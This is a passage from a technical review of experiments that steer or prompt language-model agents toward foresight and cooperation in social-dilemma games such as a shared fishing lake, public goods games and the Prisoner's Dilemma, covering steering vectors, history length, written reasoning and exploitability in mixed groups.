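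A good fit is not enough either, because some curves can fit more patterns than others. *Theory as data compression* (2026) finds that a curve called constant sensitivity covers a broader range of patterns than a hyperbolic curve with the same number of parameters. Researchers should therefore publish the share of "later" answers at every combination of delay and premium, as well as the fitted rate.

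Patience is also of little use to an agent that ignores when rewards arrive. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and most prompts told them to choose whatever brought the greatest benefit within a stated time. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that never writes out its reasoning, still chose the ten-year option 47%, 50% and 53% of the time.

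The model nearly always chose whichever option came first, which made these numbers look like guessing. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it gave the same answer in at most 6% of cases. Without a deadline, it chose the ten-year payment at least 92% of the time in either order. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all applied these deadlines almost perfectly, so the failure is not general. But the small model had a strong preference for the long term and still could not apply a date, which in the lake would look like poor foresight.

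### Reading a concept and steering it

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce its time preference. A probe trained to tell short-term from long-term answers reached its highest accuracy, 99.2%, at layer 26. This shows that the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses particular information in its hidden states. In one example, researchers ran the model on two prompts that differed only in a sentence setting an eight-month deadline. The model chose the six-month payment when the prompt included the deadline and the ten-year payment when it didn't. The researchers then copied hidden states from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 20 restored about a tenth of the difference between the two answers, while layer 24 restored nearly all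 of it. The decision therefore forms mostly between those layers.

Probing, patching and a faster approximation to patching all pointed to layers 17 to 35, which are more than half of a 36-layer model. These layers also have other functions. A probe in the same layers detected, with about 95% accuracy, whether a chain of arithmetic contained an error.

The researchers steered the model with the average difference between the layer-26 hidden states for long-term and short-term answers. They built this vector from answers without explicit time words, so that it would not simply encode vocabulary, and added it at different layers. They measured the effect as the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer.

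Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At a strength of 20, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.72 at layer 21, but only to 0.40 at layer 26, where the probe had been most accurate. The model may already have computed much of its decision by the layer where the information is easiest to read. An experimenter should therefore choose the steering layer by its effect on behaviour rather than by probe accuracy.

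The largest effect came at layer 22 with a strength of 50, where the score rose by 1.22 to 1.39. This increase corresponds to multiplying the odds of the long-term answer by $e^{1.22}$, or about 3.4. Because the score averages over tokens, this ratio is per token and does not measure how many choices changed. At a strength of 60, the text became incoherent.

The vector also changed open-ended advice. Steering toward the long term produced words such as "resilient" and "future-ready", and steering toward the short term produced talk of urgent steps. A Claude model scored the advice for its time orientation, but the researchers told it to look for explicit time-related keywords, so a vector that changed only vocabulary could also have scored well. They did not repeat the money questionnaire with the steered model, which would have been a better test.

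### A time vector tested on money

Mráz and Shenk (2026) ran that test on Qwen3-32B in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They built their vector from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, such as whether to plan a project around the next 30 days or the next ten years. They then asked the steered model 768 questions per condition, each a choice between one sum now and another after a delay of between an hour and ten years.

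They report how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model would wait, averaged over the delays. The table gives the results for layer 40.

| Steering strength | Required multiple | Share of "later" answers |
|---|---|---|
| -128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

Across layers, the required multiple was 4.6 to 14.5 times as high with negative steering as with positive steering. For random vectors of the same length, this ratio was 0.4 to 1.7, so their effects were much smaller and had no consistent direction. A generic disturbance of the model therefore cannot explain the result.

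This is the best evidence so far that a vector built from statements about the future can change choices between sooner and later rewards. However, the later sum was never smaller than the immediate one, so a model that always answered "later" would score a multiple of exactly 1, close to the 1.12 in the table. The steered model did not always answer "later", since it took the immediate money about a fifth of the time, but a weaker bias toward the word would be hard to detect. Adding offers such as $100 now or $90 in a year would reveal such a bias, because a patient agent has no reason to accept less money later. Models can choose to wait even when they gain nothing by it. While playing a recovering heroin user, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once.

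Mráz and Shenk doubt that their vector isolates time. Their long-term answers were often more abstract and strategic than the short-term ones, and the vector may capture those qualities too. On a travel-planning benchmark, moderate long-term steering raised the share of common-sense checks that the model's itineraries passed, while short-term steering lowered it. In the lake, the same vector might help agents plan for later fish as well as value them.

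The test should also differ from the training material. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) trains a "myopia" vector on questions such as whether to take $10 now or $100 after a week. If such a vector changed money choices, that would mostly show the training had worked. The questionnaire used to make the future-consequences vector has no money choices, so money choices would be a fair test of it.

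### Generosity in words and in choices

Sun and Zhang tested their altruism vector with the Dictator Game, a measure of generosity, and found that it raised gifts from $15 to as much as $55. To build the vector, they had a Claude model generate 50 moral dilemmas, prompted Qwen-2.5-7B to answer each one both altruistically and selfishly, and averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two answers.

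Steering also changed the model's explanations. At a strength of 3, average uses of "kind" per response rose from 0.02 to 1.1, while uses of "utility" fell from 0.2 to 0.02. The gifts changed along with the wording in this game, but the two changed unequally in another game, where the model had to compensate a player for an earlier loss. There, steering at a strength of 5 tripled the altruism rating the model received from another language model but raised the payment by only 50%.

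The responses also suggest why their forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving but act less so. After a betrayal, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent cautious sums of around $30, which the judge rated as highly forgiving. Without steering, the model was more likely to sympathise with the other player and to consider the gains from investing. A language model's rating of the fishers' conversation would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring how much they catch.

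Steering away from altruism worked poorly, and Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. Similarly, a future-consequences vector could still represent patience even if steering with it in reverse fails.

They also built a vector for what the model expects of other players, which changed predictions of the other player's generosity more than the altruism vector did. This matters in the lake because trust alone can make a patient fisher limit its catch. Asking a steered agent to predict the others' catches would show whether the future-consequences vector affects trust.

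A steering vector can also change choices by making particular words more likely. Chojnacki found that the "sacrifice" feature reduced defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but features for the colour words that stood for the two moves also changed the defection rate. In the lake, the move is a number, so a vector could save fish just by making small numbers more likely. Asking half of the agents how many tons to catch, and the other half how many to leave in the water, would reveal this, because a vector that favours small numbers would reduce both answers.

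### A battery for a future-consequences vector

Three kinds of choice can distinguish between most of the explanations. The table gives the predicted changes for an anonymous, one-round game in which both players receive their payoffs at once.

| Choice | More patience | More concern for others | More caution | A pull toward the word "later" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 now or $100 in 60 days | Waits more often | No change | May take the $80, in case the later payment fails | Waits more often |
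| $100 now or $90 in 60 days | Takes the $100 | Takes the $100 | Takes the $100 | Sometimes waits |
| How much of $100 to give away | No change | Gives more | No change | No change |
| $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100 | No change | No change | Takes the $5 more often | No change |

The gamble in the last row is worth $10 on average, so a cautious agent gives up money by refusing it. Caution could look just like patience in the lake, which makes it a serious alternative explanation there, but the two can favor opposite options in the first choice. If the agent's explanations change but none of its choices do, the vector has probably changed only the words the agent uses.

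All these tests should use the layers and strength that worked in the lake, and present the options in both orders. Otherwise the results may reflect only the tendency of an agent like Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to choose the first option.

The fourth test compares the vectors themselves. The cosine of the angle between the future-consequences vector $v$ and an altruism vector $w$ from the same model and layer is

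$$\cos\theta = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

In a model with 2,560 numbers per hidden state, such as Qwen3-4B, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is unlikely to be chance. At that cosine, steering by 50 units along $v$ also moves the hidden state 10 units along the altruism vector $w$. The researcher can subtract the part of $v$ that lies along $w$ and repeat the lake game. If the fish still last longer, the overlap with altruism was not essential. The same comparison works for a caution vector.

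A cosine near zero does not prove that two vectors are unrelated. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the directions for time preference and arithmetic errors were close to perpendicular, yet the time probe could predict errors better than chance in several layers. Ong and colleagues also found that the angle between two vectors was a poor guide to side effects. Measuring the angle takes little compute, but the behavioural tests should carry more weight.

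Published studies have run parts of this battery on different vectors. Mráz and Shenk ran the money-delay test on a time vector, but not the Dictator Game or a risk task. Sun and Zhang ran the Dictator Game on an altruism vector, and Fan and colleagues ran a gambling task on risk vectors. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the angle between a time direction and one for arithmetic errors, but did not compare the time direction with altruism or caution. No published study appears to have run all four tests on a vector meant to make agents consider future consequences.

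Tak and colleagues came closest, using emotion vectors to steer Qwen3-4B and testing it on risk, delay and Dictator Game tasks, among others. Steering towards sadness made the model give more away and also reduced its preference for gambles with known odds. An experimenter who had run only one of the tasks would have missed one of these changes. Tak and colleagues limited these tests to models that write out their reasoning, because other models too often broke basic rules of consistent choice, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A short consistency check before the battery would show whether a model's preferences are stable enough to measure.

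A steering vector may also have larger effects in one-off choices than in the lake. Cook, Modig and colleagues observed in *What Do LLMs Want?* that steering tends to work better in simple allocation games than in tasks with many steps. The battery should therefore include the sole-owner version of the lake, where more patience or foresight can still improve the catch but more generosity cannot.

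## Memory length and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues report in *The Memory Curse* that Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of a Trust Game when it could see one past round, but in only 6.9% of its choices when it could see 80. When it could see 80 rounds but was told to answer without reasoning, it again cooperated every time. Memory length and written reasoning can therefore obscure the effect of a trait prompt or a steering vector, or bring cooperation so close to 0% or 100% that the effect has no room to appear.

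### Longer histories, less cooperation

Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four repeated games, with two or three copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a Trust Game in which both players choose at once, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the last game, each player claims between 2 and 5 points, and only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Both players receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the player who claimed less gains 2 more points and the other loses 2.

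The prompt told agents to maximise their long-run payoff and gave a 99% chance of another round. Against a partner that never forgives, a selfish player needs a discount factor of 5/8 to cooperate in the Trust Game, 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 1/4 in the Traveler's Dilemma. Agents that followed the prompt were therefore patient enough to cooperate in all four. (A real 1% chance of stopping would end a game after about 100 rounds on average. Several of the published tables cover 500 rounds, so the games probably continued whatever the prompt said.)

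Agents could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The table gives cooperation rates for some combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0% | 75.4% | 50.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
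| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 50.2% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In 18 of the 28 combinations, agents cooperated less with a history of 80 rounds than with a history of two. The drop exceeded 20 percentage points in 15 of these, but was only 3 points for Mistral-7B in the Trust Game. In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed above 90% at every history length of two rounds or more.

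Small differences in history length can also affect cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 84.9% with three rounds of history to 36.2% with five. The apple game used to test the future-consequences prompt also showed agents five recent experiences.

Agents given a long history still see old defections. Suppose each of two agents defects by accident in 1% of rounds. A two-round history then contains at least one defection about 4% of the time, while an 80-round history does about 80% of the time. If agents retaliate whenever they see a defection, each retaliation adds another defection to the history.

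This feedback also makes results vary widely between runs. In the Traveler's Dilemma with 40 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. One run at 100% and two at about 1% would produce these figures.

None of the four games has a stock that can run out. In the lake, agents can also learn from past rounds how the fish regrow, so a longer history could improve their foresight while reducing their trust.

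### What the word counts measure

Liu and colleagues suggest that longer histories make agents think less about the future. To test this, they counted words in 378,000 passages of written reasoning and computed

$$\text{forward-looking ratio} = \frac{F}{F+H},$$

where $F$ is the number of forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", and $H$ is the number of history-following terms, such as "betray" and "pattern". With 80 rounds in view, the average ratio was 0.504 in the combinations that kept cooperating and 0.340 in the rest.

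The forward-looking list also includes "forgive", "win-win" and the beginnings of "mutual cooperation" and "maintain cooperation". This means the ratio partly measures the intention to cooperate, so its correlation with cooperation is weak evidence about foresight. Agents may also be echoing the prompt, which contains "future" and "long-term". The other list has similar problems. It includes "consistently", but one Llama-4-Scout agent reasoned that it should keep cooperating because both players had "consistently" made the highest claim.

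Other word-matching studies face the same difficulty. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) searched agents' private thoughts for signs of defection and found that phrases like "wait for response" matched both deliberate delay and innocent remarks about pending requests. Its stricter measure excludes these phrases. A better forward-looking ratio would also exclude every word about cooperation, and the researchers would check a sample of passages by hand.

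In a separate count, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer cooperative words with an 80-round history than with a two-round history, but only slightly fewer defensive words. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents lose their cooperative intent rather than becoming more suspicious. But this model also cooperated much less with the longer history, and an agent that has decided to defect has less reason to write about cooperation.

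### Replacing the past

A longer history both lengthens the prompt and adds old defections. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced most of it with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table compares cooperation under a history of 78 invented rounds and two real ones with cooperation under ordinary histories.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real |
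|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

Both histories are 80 rounds long, so the difference in results must come from their content. The effect fades as real rounds return to the history. With 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 11.6% of the time.

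The invented rounds must do more than remove old defections, because every model cooperated more with them than with a two-round history, which also removes those defections. An agent that reads about 78 rounds of cooperation has good reason to trust its partner, even if it is no more patient and understands the game no better. The test shows that agents respond to their partners' records, but not that a bad record makes them less forward-looking. It also doesn't rule out a smaller effect of length itself. Padding a two-round history with irrelevant text to the length of an 80-round one would test this.

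In the Traveler's Dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tried an invented past that mixed rounds of the highest claims with rounds of the lowest. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative past and 3.1% after the mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in both cases.

### Training on forward-looking reasoning

Liu and colleagues also tried to change the reasoning directly. They collected passages that six models had written in the public goods game, then had Llama-3.3-70B rate them for forward-looking content, coherence and specific use of the history. They used 1,751 highly rated passages to train a small set of extra weights for Mistral-7B.

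When the model could see 80 rounds of history, training raised cooperation from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game, from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game. Results were less stable in the Traveler's Dilemma, where cooperation rose from 16.6% to 95.9% but 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed into low claims at some history lengths. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding changed little after training.

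Nobody selected the passages by the action they ended in, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could therefore have learned the action instead of the reasoning. Their best counterargument comes from the Traveler's Dilemma. Agents cooperate in the public goods game by answering "A0", but in the Traveler's Dilemma "A0" is the most selfish claim. A model that had merely learned to answer "A0" would have done badly there. (They also argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma used labels that were absent from training. But the rules they print use "A0" for cooperation in that game and in the Trust Game, so success in those two games says little about this.)

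The Traveler's Dilemma rules out the explanation that the model memorised a label, but the model may still have learned a general habit of cooperating rather than learned to look ahead. Playing it against a partner that always defects would help separate the two. A forward-looking agent should soon stop cooperating because it has nothing to gain, while an agent with a cooperative habit would continue. The trained model played only against copies of itself, so it probably never met such a partner. Another useful control would be to train a second copy on passages that end in cooperation but don't discuss the future. If that copy improves as much, the forward-looking content does not explain the improvement.

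The size of the improvement from training depended on the history length. In the public goods game, training added 25 points when agents saw two rounds of history and almost 50 points when they saw 80 rounds. The effect of a trait prompt or a steering vector could also depend on history length, so two studies of the same intervention might disagree only because their agents saw different amounts of history.

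### Answering without reasoning

In another test, Liu and colleagues told agents to give only their action, with no explanation. For each model, their summary highlights the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most. The full results for the 80-round history are more mixed. Removing the reasoning raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, lowered it in four and made no difference in seven, with an average rise of about 10 points. The table shows some of the largest changes in each direction.

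| Model and game | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 6.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 8.0% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Traveler's Dilemma | 35.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Traveler's Dilemma | 100.0% | 66.6% |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed in every round of the public goods game, even with no history to show whether anyone else was contributing. Gemma-3-12B contributed in no rounds. Both behaviors look like fixed habits, although Llama's helps the group, so more cooperation without written reasoning does not mean more foresight.

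The two GPT-OSS models changed comparatively little. They are reasoning models, so they may still have reasoned when told to leave out the explanation.

(The results without reasoning for a history of three rounds look wrong. Gemma-3-12B's rate in the public goods game is 79.2% at that length and 0.0% at every other, while its rate with reasoning is 71.0%. Several other models show the same jump toward their results with reasoning, so these runs may have used the wrong prompt.)

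Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that, in their Prisoner's Dilemma, models with 32 billion parameters or more cooperated when they answered directly but mostly moved toward defection when they reasoned in writing. Llama-8B defected in almost every round either way. When the larger models reasoned in a private scratchpad, their play varied widely between repetitions.

### Reasoning models in public goods games

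Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game in groups of four. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered in a single step and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps of reasoning. The game doubled contributions and split them equally among the group, so each point contributed returned only half a point to the contributor. With no later round to consider, a selfish player does best by keeping its points. Defecting after reasoning is therefore correct for such a player and is not evidence about foresight. The steps may also have encouraged selfishness, since GPT-4o wrote them and one example ends with a step to "ensure self-interest".

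Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same company, using 100 trials each. GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials and o1 in 20. Gemini-2.0-Flash contributed in all 100, but its "Thinking" version contributed in two. The smallest gap was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 trials without extended thinking and 93 with it. This comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because extended thinking is a setting of the same model. Extended thinking also lowered the model's average gift in the Dictator Game from 41% of the money to 32%.

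In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. The prompt did not mention that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain, so the o1 agents had little reason to plan for later rounds, at least at the start.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game, in which seven agents played 15 rounds and could see the previous five. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, decided how many to contribute, and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and one without sanctions. The table gives the averages for some of the models.

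| Model | Type | Contribution, in tokens | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, but within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort. This trend is uncertain because the high-effort result comes from a single run, but it does not suggest that more reasoning reduces contributions. Payoffs fell as contributions rose, probably because higher-effort agents used more punishment relative to rewards, and each punishment token costs its target three tokens.

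### Whether the game explains the difference

In GovSim, by contrast, van Erven and colleagues found an advantage for reasoning models. Differences between the games could explain this. To save the lake, an agent has to work out how much the group can take and what will be left next month, and reasoning can correct mistakes about both. In a one-round public goods game, the calculation is easy and favours free-riding. GovSim's prompt also tells agents to maximise their income over many months, so a reasoning agent that follows it has a selfish motive to protect the stock.

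Results from 2026 complicate this explanation. In the plain common-pool game of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, o3 sustained the resource in every run, but o4-mini did so in only 40%. The four other models in the main results, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, also sustained it in every run. In a separate test of whether models could choose a sustainable amount, o4-mini had the lowest score, 82%, and every model that scored at least 86% sustained the resource in the game. These results are consistent with calculation mattering, but they don't fit the idea that reasoning models are always better at it. The comparison is also imperfect because all the models were prompted to reason before answering.

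That game is also a weaker dilemma than the lake, because players earn points for what they leave in the pool as well as for what they take. Four players start with a pool of 120 dollars, and whatever they leave doubles, up to 120. Suppose they normally take 15 dollars each. A player who takes 18 earns an extra 0.25 points in that round but loses 0.5 points in the next if all four share the cost of refilling the pool. A selfish player who looks one round ahead therefore has reason to stop at 15, so survival may depend more on foresight than on willingness to cooperate.

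The cleanest evidence from repeated games comes from switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, most of them ten rounds long with a known end. In the games of cooperation, the versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, in one order or the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking and 28.5% without. Which company had made a model predicted cooperation better than whether the model could reason. (Models wrote a visible explanation even with thinking off, so this tests the effect of additional reasoning rather than of any reasoning at all.)

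Comparisons between different models can't isolate reasoning in this way. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares older models such as GPT-4o with newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.2, but notes that the two groups also differ in size, training data and safety training. Results from such comparisons also vary. The small reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested cooperated more in one-round games than ordinary models did, while Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models of both kinds defected throughout their unmodified dilemmas.

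The difference between the games is thus a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tests it directly. A test would run one model with reasoning on and off in both the lake game and a public goods game. The public goods game would have five players and double their contributions, which makes the temptation to be selfish as strong as in the lake game. Both games would last equally long, and players would not know when they will end. If reasoning helps in the lake game and hurts in the public goods game, the type of game matters.

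### What to fix and what to vary

In an experiment on foresight, the history length, record format and reasoning setting should be the same in every condition. The main comparison is then worth repeating with at least two history lengths, such as the last two months and the whole game in a twelve-month fishing game. The write-up should also state what the records contain, since a list of everyone's catches gives an agent more reason to retaliate than a list of stock levels does.

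The content of the history needs a separate control because the treatment changes it. If a trait prompt makes fishers take less in the first month, every agent sees a more cooperative record in the second, and trust alone may then sustain cooperation. To measure the prompt's direct effect, an experimenter can show treated and baseline agents the same invented history and ask each for its next catch. In one version, all five fishers take 10 tons a month for three months. In another, one fisher takes 20 tons in the second month, and both groups of agents face the smaller stock that results. A prompt that works only after the cooperative history may stop working once a fisher overfishes.

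The experimenter should use the same model throughout, with written reasoning switched on for half of the runs in each condition, and should check the number of tokens it generates, including hidden ones, to confirm that it isn't reasoning in the other half. If a trait prompt reduces catches only when the agent reasons in writing, the prompt probably works by changing what the agent considers before it chooses. If the prompt reduces catches equally without reasoning, the agent may simply have learned from it that a person with that trait takes less.

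## Groups that include self-interested agents

Suppose a prompt makes four of the lake's five fishers take 10 tons each, and the fifth, who doesn't have the prompt, takes the remaining 60. The lake is empty after one month. If nobody had the prompt and all five asked for as much as they could, each would get about 20 tons. With the prompt, each treated fisher therefore gets 10 tons less, the untreated one gets 40 more, and no fish are saved. Most of the experiments described so far could not detect this problem, because every agent in a group received the same intervention.

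### Restraint beside a greedy neighbour

The outcome also depends on how the treated fishers react. The table shows three reactions to a fifth fisher who asks for 30 tons every month.

| What the four treated fishers do | Months with fish | Total for each treated fisher | Total for the greedy fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 tons each, whatever happens | 2 | 20 | 50 |
| Take 5 tons each to make room | 12 | 60 | 360 |
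| Take 10 tons, then match the largest catch of the previous month | 2 | 22 | 42 |

When the other fishers make room for a self-interested one, the group gets perfect scores for survival and efficiency because it catches 600 tons in a year. Only the equality score, 60%, shows that one fisher took most of the catch.

Matching is a form of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only as long as the others do. It does not save the lake from a fisher who keeps taking 30 tons, but that fisher ends up with 42 tons and could have had 120 by holding back. A greedy fisher who understands how the others will react therefore has a reason to stop. The threat of matching does not deter a fisher who ignores next month, or one who takes 60 tons at once and leaves nothing to compete for.

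The long-term trait prompt does not mention other players, so it could lead to any of these reactions. Only mixed groups can show which.

### Nine agents in the apple game

In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen and colleagues put nine Llama-3.1-70B agents into the larger version of Common Harvest, which lasts up to 200 steps. They tested every mixture from one agent with the long-term prompt and eight self-interested agents to the reverse. The group's reward rose with the number of long-term agents.

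This shows that the prompt can help a group even if some members lack it. But Nguyen and colleagues discuss only the group's performance and do not say how much each type of agent earned, and a higher total can hide severe exploitation. Take an extreme case in which eight agents never pick an apple and the ninth picks one at every step. By the rules of the game, the ninth agent would collect about

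$$\frac{10}{1}+\frac{10}{2}+\dots+\frac{10}{10}\approx 29$$

apples from the first region before it was bare, and as many again from the second. Its 59 or so apples are worth about 290, and the game lasts about 60 steps. Nine greedy agents would collect only about 21 apples between them, worth a little over 100. Replacing eight greedy agents with eight idle ones would thus nearly triple the group's reward, and the one remaining greedy agent would receive all of it.

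The real long-term agents were probably not this passive. Average earnings for each type, at each mixture, would show how close they came.

### A measure of exploitability

The Schelling diagrams of Hughes and colleagues, which compare a player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting, suggest a simple measure. For an intervention, the most revealing comparison is at the edge of the diagram, where nobody else has received it:

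$$E = 1 - \frac{G_T}{G_U}.$$

$G_T$ is the average total gain of a single treated agent in an otherwise untreated group, and $G_U$ is the average total gain of an agent in a group with no treated agents. $E$ is the share of its earnings that an agent loses by being the only one with the intervention. A negative value means the agent gains.

Suppose that untreated fishers ask for 25 tons each. In a group of five, each gets 20 tons and the lake is empty, so $G_U = 20$. A lone treated fisher asks for 10 tons and gets them, while each of the others gets 22.5. Then

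$$E = 1 - \frac{10}{20} = 0.5.$$

The group still catches 100 tons and the lake still collapses in the first month, so the treatment changes neither the total catch nor the survival time. But the treated fisher loses half of its income to its neighbours.

The result depends on how much the untreated agents ask for. If they ask for 12 tons each, the lake lasts three months, and a treated fisher who keeps asking for 10 gets about 30 tons instead of 32, a loss of less than 10%. $E$ can also be negative in a game with conversation, if the treated agent persuades the others to fish less. If total gains can be zero or negative, the difference $G_U - G_T$ is a safer measure than the ratio.

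A low $E$ isn't enough to recommend an intervention, because an intervention that does nothing has an $E$ of zero. So $E$ has to be read alongside the improvement in groups where every agent is treated.

Tewolde and colleagues give an example of real exploitation, although the exploited party was a whole model rather than a treated agent. In their one-shot dilemmas, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, while the five newer models nearly always defected. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged -0.13 and would have done better by defecting, while the other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14.

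### A greedy newcomer and a long memory

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested the opposite case, a single greedy agent in a cooperative group. Four GPT-4o agents managed a resource for three months. Then a fifth joined, which was told to maximise its own profit without concern for the others' welfare. It had not seen what happened in the first three months.

| Measure | Ordinary groups | Groups with the newcomer |
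|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Survival time, in months | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gain per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality | 94.4% | 71.7% |

The survival rate fell by three runs out of 15 (five in each of three stories), which could easily be chance. The fall in equality is harder to dismiss, because the three months of harvests the newcomer missed don't fully explain it. If everyone had taken 10 units in every month they were present, equality would still have been about 96%.

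Some groups coped with the newcomer. In one run, it took a large amount in its first month, and the original four agents then persuaded it to harvest less. The agents had no prompt about the future, so the experiment tests how robust GPT-4o's ordinary cooperation is. The newcomer both had selfish instructions and did not know the group's past. Testing a newcomer with ordinary instructions would separate the effects of these two changes.

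An agent can undermine cooperation without being instructed to act selfishly. Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw the last two rounds with agents that saw the last 80. Longer histories often reduced cooperation when all agents saw the same number of rounds. In the two-player Trust Game, mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs in which both agents had short histories. In every model, the agent with the long history cooperated less than its partner, by 10 to 28 percentage points.

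In the three-player public goods game, replacing short-history agents with long-history ones lowered the group's earnings. Liu and colleagues report that even one long-history agent could lead the other two to retaliate. They describe GPT-OSS-20B as falling from a highly cooperative state, but it had cooperated in only 43.5% of choices when all three agents had short histories.

When two GPT-OSS-20B agents had long histories, the third still cooperated about 33 points more often than they did. Liu and colleagues call this resilience, but the other two are also exploiting the third agent. In this game, each agent gets 1 point if none contributes. If one contributes alone, it gets 0.5 points and the other two get 1.5 each. An intervention that makes an agent keep cooperating with such partners has a high $E$.

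### How many cooperators a group needs

Experiments with trained agents show that whether a group with self-interested members can cooperate depends on what the cooperators do. Hughes and colleagues compared agents penalized for earning more than the others ("guilt") with agents penalized for earning less ("envy"). Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where in groups of five guilty agents, two came to do most of the cleaning. But guilty agents had to make up most of the group, and Hughes and colleagues describe them as "quite exploitable". In Harvest, a single envious agent among five could preserve the apples by fining the others. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where fining a free-rider does not in itself clear any waste.

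A simplified version of their model shows why guilt needs company. Suppose that $x$ of $N$ players cooperate, and that in the short run a cooperator earns $C$ and a defector earns $D$, which is more. A defector is then ahead of the group's average by $(D-C)x/N$. If guilt subtracts $g$ times this lead, defecting feels worse than cooperating only when

$$D - g(D-C)\frac{x}{N} < C, \quad\text{or}\quad x > \frac{N}{g}.$$

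At $g = 2$, more than half of the group must already be cooperating. When few agents cooperate, a defector is ahead of almost no one and so has little to feel guilty about.

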